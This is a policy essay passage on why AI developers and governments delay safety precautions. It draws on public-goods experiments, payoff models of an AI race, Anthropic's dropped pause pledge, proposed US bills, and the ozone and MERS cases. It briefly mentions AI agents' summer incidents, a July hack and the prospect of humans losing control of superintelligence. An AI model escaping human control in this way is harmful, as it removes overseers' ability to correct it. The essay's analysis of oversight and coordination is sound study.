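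The most concrete promise was to allow outside monitors. Altman and Elon Musk agreed to Amodei's proposal for independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and on 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to go back on this, but OpenAI says it remains committed. How useful the monitors are will depend largely on whether they can publish what they find and whether a company can end the arrangement when it dislikes the results.

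OpenAI also added Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, to its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's post. Christiano said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment. OpenAI had almost certainly decided on the appointment before the post, because such appointments take time to arrange.

Washington did not respond quickly to the signatories. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI, one of which would put government evaluators inside the companies.

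On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, the legislators who sponsored three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They were reacting to what AI agents had done, which is a reason not to give the staff warnings too much credit for changes in the law.

The warnings got the public's attention. People viewed Coxon's post more than 170 million times within ten days, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. But that figure includes people who scrolled past or laughed at it. Most American voters had already agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had limited room to grow. A better test of the warnings' effect would be whether more voters now choose a candidate because of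 AI.

Anthropic's candour also brought it new critics. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. Within a week, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

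The complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, and a company that calls its own work dangerous should expect people to ask why it continues that work. But Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and its head of alignment had publicly admitted that the company had no plan. Executives at other companies may conclude that they are safer if their staff say less.

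## Why governments and companies postpone precautions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Two months later, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). All four men had been warning about AI for years, so disbelief in the risks is a poor explanation for what their companies did, and experiments with small groups suggest a better one.

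### Six players and €120

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of what they had left. The risk was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

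Each student has €40, and a fair share of the €120 is €20, so a student who pays it keeps €20 for certain if the group succeeds. A student who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The two outcomes are therefore worth the same on average at a 50% risk.

The groups that faced a 10% risk had no good reason to reach the target, because their members would have given up half their money to avoid a small chance of losing it. At a 50% risk, paying and not paying leave a student with the same amount on average, so only a student who dislikes gambling should prefer to pay.

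When failure carried a 90% risk of losing the remaining money, everyone was better off in a group that succeeded, yet half the groups failed. Paying helped only if enough others paid too. A student who put in €20 while the group fell short could expect to keep just €2, less than the €4 expected by someone who paid nothing. A student who expected the others to pay the full amount could pay nothing and keep €40. Each student had to guess what the rest would do, and a few wrong guesses could make a group fail even if its members were willing to pay.

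Talking makes such guesses easier. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better in a similar game when players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Determined free riders ignored these messages, but players who were willing to pay kept paying for longer after their group had fallen behind.

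### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money their group needed to avoid a loss, but some of the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's (2012) *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* did not. In that study, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought earned each of the ten members €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 on average. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they were free to break their pledges.

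Twenty groups knew that they had to buy 150 chips to avoid the loss, and 18 of them did. The other 20 knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and that a spinning wheel would pick it after they had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the loss. Sixteen of them had bought fewer than 100 chips, so they would have suffered it whatever number the wheel picked.

Individual incentives explain most of the difference. If a group needs 150 chips and each member buys 15, a member who buys only 14 saves €1 but makes every member, including herself, lose €15. If the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also earns her €0.05, so she pays €1 for something worth €0.20 to her and €2 to the group as a whole.

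Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the loss.

Compared with the others, the students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average against 150, but bought about half as many chips. Roughly four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where countries agree on an ambitious goal, pledge too little to meet it and may deliver even less.

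A narrower range of possible thresholds would have helped, because each chip would then have removed more of the risk. With these payoffs, buying the last chip benefits the buyer once the range is smaller than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line of this kind. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

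The players were students who played once for a few euros, whereas real governments can bargain for years and punish one another. But AI companies resemble the groups that waited for the wheel, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can no longer control it. A company that stops early also bears the whole loss from stopping, while everyone shares the reduction in risk.

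### What voters reward

People turn to government when voluntary contributions fail because it can make everyone pay. But elected politicians also need votes, and in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that Americans rewarded the wrong kind of disaster spending. They compared federal disaster spending in about 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

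Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, even though each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime.

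The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims.

Voters apparently rewarded money that reached them personally, which prevention projects such as flood walls do not provide. The evidence fits this explanation better than the short-sightedness blamed in the paper's title. Even projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, although they prevented about as much damage as longer ones. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris,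 had no measurable effect.

Healy and Malhotra couldn't test whether news coverage mattered, but when a wall prevents a flood, reporters have little to cover. The $15 saving is also an average over past projects. If governments chose the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less, though it could save much less and still be worth building.

### Who pays now and who benefits later

Even if voters aren't especially short-sighted, a short term of office gives politicians little reason to prepare for rare dangers. A mayor who serves four years has about a 96% chance of leaving office without facing a flood that strikes once a century on average. In that case, voters would see no benefit during her term from a flood wall she had raised taxes to build, and they would have no flood damage to blame her for if she hadn't built it.

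The people who pay for a precaution also tend to be better organised than those it protects. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake will organise more readily than many people with little at stake. If five companies had to pay equally for the $10 billion precaution against a 2% chance of a $2 trillion loss, each would lose $2 billion and could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists to stop it. The expected benefit is $40 billion, but spread over eight billion people that is $5 each, and hardly anyone would write to a legislator over so little.

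Someone who fears that AI will kill her has far more than $5 at stake, but she too may leave the writing to others. Many of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction can't write because they haven't been born.

### The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios and many others say AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives invented yearly profits, in billions of dollars, for two companies that can each pause or race.

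| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 10, B earns 80 |
| **Company A races** | A earns 80, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B pauses, A earns 80 by racing and 50 by pausing. If B races, A earns 30 by racing and 10 by pausing. A therefore races either way, and B does the same for the same reason. They earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each by both pausing. Promising each other to pause wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

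The table assumes that two racing companies earn less than two that pause, perhaps because they spend so much on computers. That may be false. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 68 points and two careful ones earn 59 if no disaster happens. The careful pair does better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Someone who thinks that AI carries little risk will see no dilemma in two companies competing to make useful products.

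### When a company fears the disaster too

The profits in the table also leave out what a catastrophe would cost the companies. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one company races, 15% if both race and zero if both pause. Let K be this cost to each company in billions of dollars, including whatever its leaders would pay to stay alive.

If B pauses, A gets 80 − 0.10K by racing and 50 by pausing, so it should pause once K is above 300. If B races, A gets 30 − 0.15K by racing and 10 − 0.10K by pausing, so it should pause once K is above 400. Below 300 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 400 both companies pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between 300 and 400, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, which is much the same problem that Milinski's students had at 90% risk.

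*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence. The model produces these three outcomes and a fourth, in which the leading country pauses while the other races to overtake it. Countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because racing might gain a country nothing.

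Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more realistic, and cite expert statements and opinion polls that show growing concern. But their model depends on how much national leaders fear losing control, and leaders may not share the public's concern. Two of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but readers may want to be more cautious about the team's interpretation of the polls.

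*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that rivals will race however terrible the catastrophe would be. A disaster would hit the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when a company compares winning with losing. In the example, this is correct if B will race whatever A does and A would add nothing to the danger by joining, because A's expected loss from a catastrophe is then the same whether or not it races. It is wrong if A's work makes a catastrophe more likely, or if B would stop when A did.

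In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The companies care only about profit and would lose all of it in a disaster, which becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. They race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At levels in between, they could settle into either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

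A simple version of the model shows how much risk such companies would put up with. Suppose the yearly risk jumps to h as soon as AI gets ahead of safety and stays there. Let G be the yearly growth in each company's profits when both race, and let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Starting level with each other and with safety, both companies earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing when

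h > (1 − g)G

If profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the yearly chance of disaster, h, has to exceed 10% before two companies that care only about profit would prefer not to race. At 9%, both would still race, although the public would face that risk every year. Fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain companies, but it may do so only when the danger is greater than any government should accept.

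Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the model, a company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by racing in secret. But the details that would let rivals check on one another would often also help them catch up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators say that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing.

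### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, but the company dropped it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger levels. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. The second reason was that governments had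 moved slowly and now cared more about growth and competition. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND calls the highest standard of security against theft by foreign states "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". It argues that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

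Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it can't yet do so itself.

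Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

The company's reasoning is sound if its rivals will race whatever it does. In the payoff table, a company that pauses alone earns 10 instead of 30, and the world gains little from the pause if the rival's work is just as dangerous. But the new conditions will be hard to meet, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every serious competitor, and competitors hide their work. If they all adopted the same policy, they might be like Macy and Evtushenko's group, each waiting for somebody else to go first.

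Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg to be let go when he hears the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful in the same way, because a company needs it most when pausing has become expensive. Anthropic did benefit from its old policy, which it credits with pushing it to build better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic's safeguards were affordable, and it gave up its promise before it had to pay for a long pause. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

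By late 2026, companies were discussing a limit that all of them could adopt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base the limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would commit not to pass a given level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

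Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in reply but pointed out that the measure doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

A number like this would at least be clearer than the danger levels that Anthropic struggled to apply. It would give companies a known threshold, like the 150 chips in Magdeburg. But students who fell short lost their money at once, while a company that passed an agreed limit would probably suffer no immediate consequences, so somebody would have to check for violations and punish them.

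### What governments had proposed by December 2026

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The three main federal AI bills in the United States support the comparison. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

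American officials can act much faster when they want to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. The department did this without a new law, so slow procedures can't fully explain the delay in Washington.

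Another reason is competition with China. Axios quotes the Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If true, this would justify racing, at least for a government that thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than the added risk. But the Treasury is assuming that China would race whatever the United States did. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation. The essay is far from an offer to pause, but it suggests that the American government could ask what China would agree to before concluding that it would agree to nothing.

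On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that such principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

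There is a sound argument for waiting for an international agreement before passing a national law, because a British law would do little to restrain companies based in California or China. A government may also learn something useful by waiting. But if every country waits and the negotiations fail, none of them will have a law. The European Union passed its AI Act without waiting for the United States or China.

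### The ozone layer

Governments do sometimes act in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned CFCs almost completely, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

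Cutting CFCs cost little compared with the harm it prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would be well worth the cost to the United States even if no other country made them, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, governments knew whom to regulate and could count what each factory produced.

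Those companies could also sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when a treaty became a serious possibility. The substitutes were cheap partly because companies expected a law, so an estimate of the cost of a ban based on the products on sale in 1982 would have been too high.

The treaty's members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, which penalized countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a country would want to join as long as it expected the others to join. In the payoff table, a penalty of more than $30 billion on a company that raced while its rival paused would have the same effect, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

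### South Korea after MERS

South Korea prepared for a large epidemic because it had handled a small one badly. In May 2015 a traveller came home from the Middle East with MERS, a severe coronavirus disease. It spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, and many South Koreans were furious.

Afterwards, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency without waiting for full approval, and officials could trace infections through phone and bank card records. It also hired more people to investigate outbreaks. When Covid-19 reached the country in January 2020, officials met test manufacturers within about a week of the first case and approved the first test on 4 February.

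About 900 of South Korea's 52 million people died of Covid-19 in 2020, compared with roughly 350,000 of 330 million Americans, a death rate about 60 times as high. Widespread mask-wearing and tight border controls also helped South Korea, so its preparations after MERS explain only part of the difference. MERS had also changed the country's politics, because voters who had just seen one government fail to prepare for an epidemic were more likely to notice whether the next government prepared.

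### How AI compares

AI shares one of the ozone negotiators' advantages. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But nobody can sell a safe substitute for a more capable AI system, whereas a refrigerator works about as well with a different gas. A company that pauses loses profits, and its customers lose whatever the next model would have done for them. If researchers found a cheap way to make powerful systems safe, companies would have much less reason to resist a rule requiring it.

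Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for CFCs, because inspectors can weigh a chemical but can't directly measure how close a model is to escaping control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If its competitors did the same, each company would have better grounds for believing that the others had slowed down.

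For AI, the nearest thing to MERS has been the July hack. It made the danger easier to picture, but it killed nobody and directly harmed few voters.
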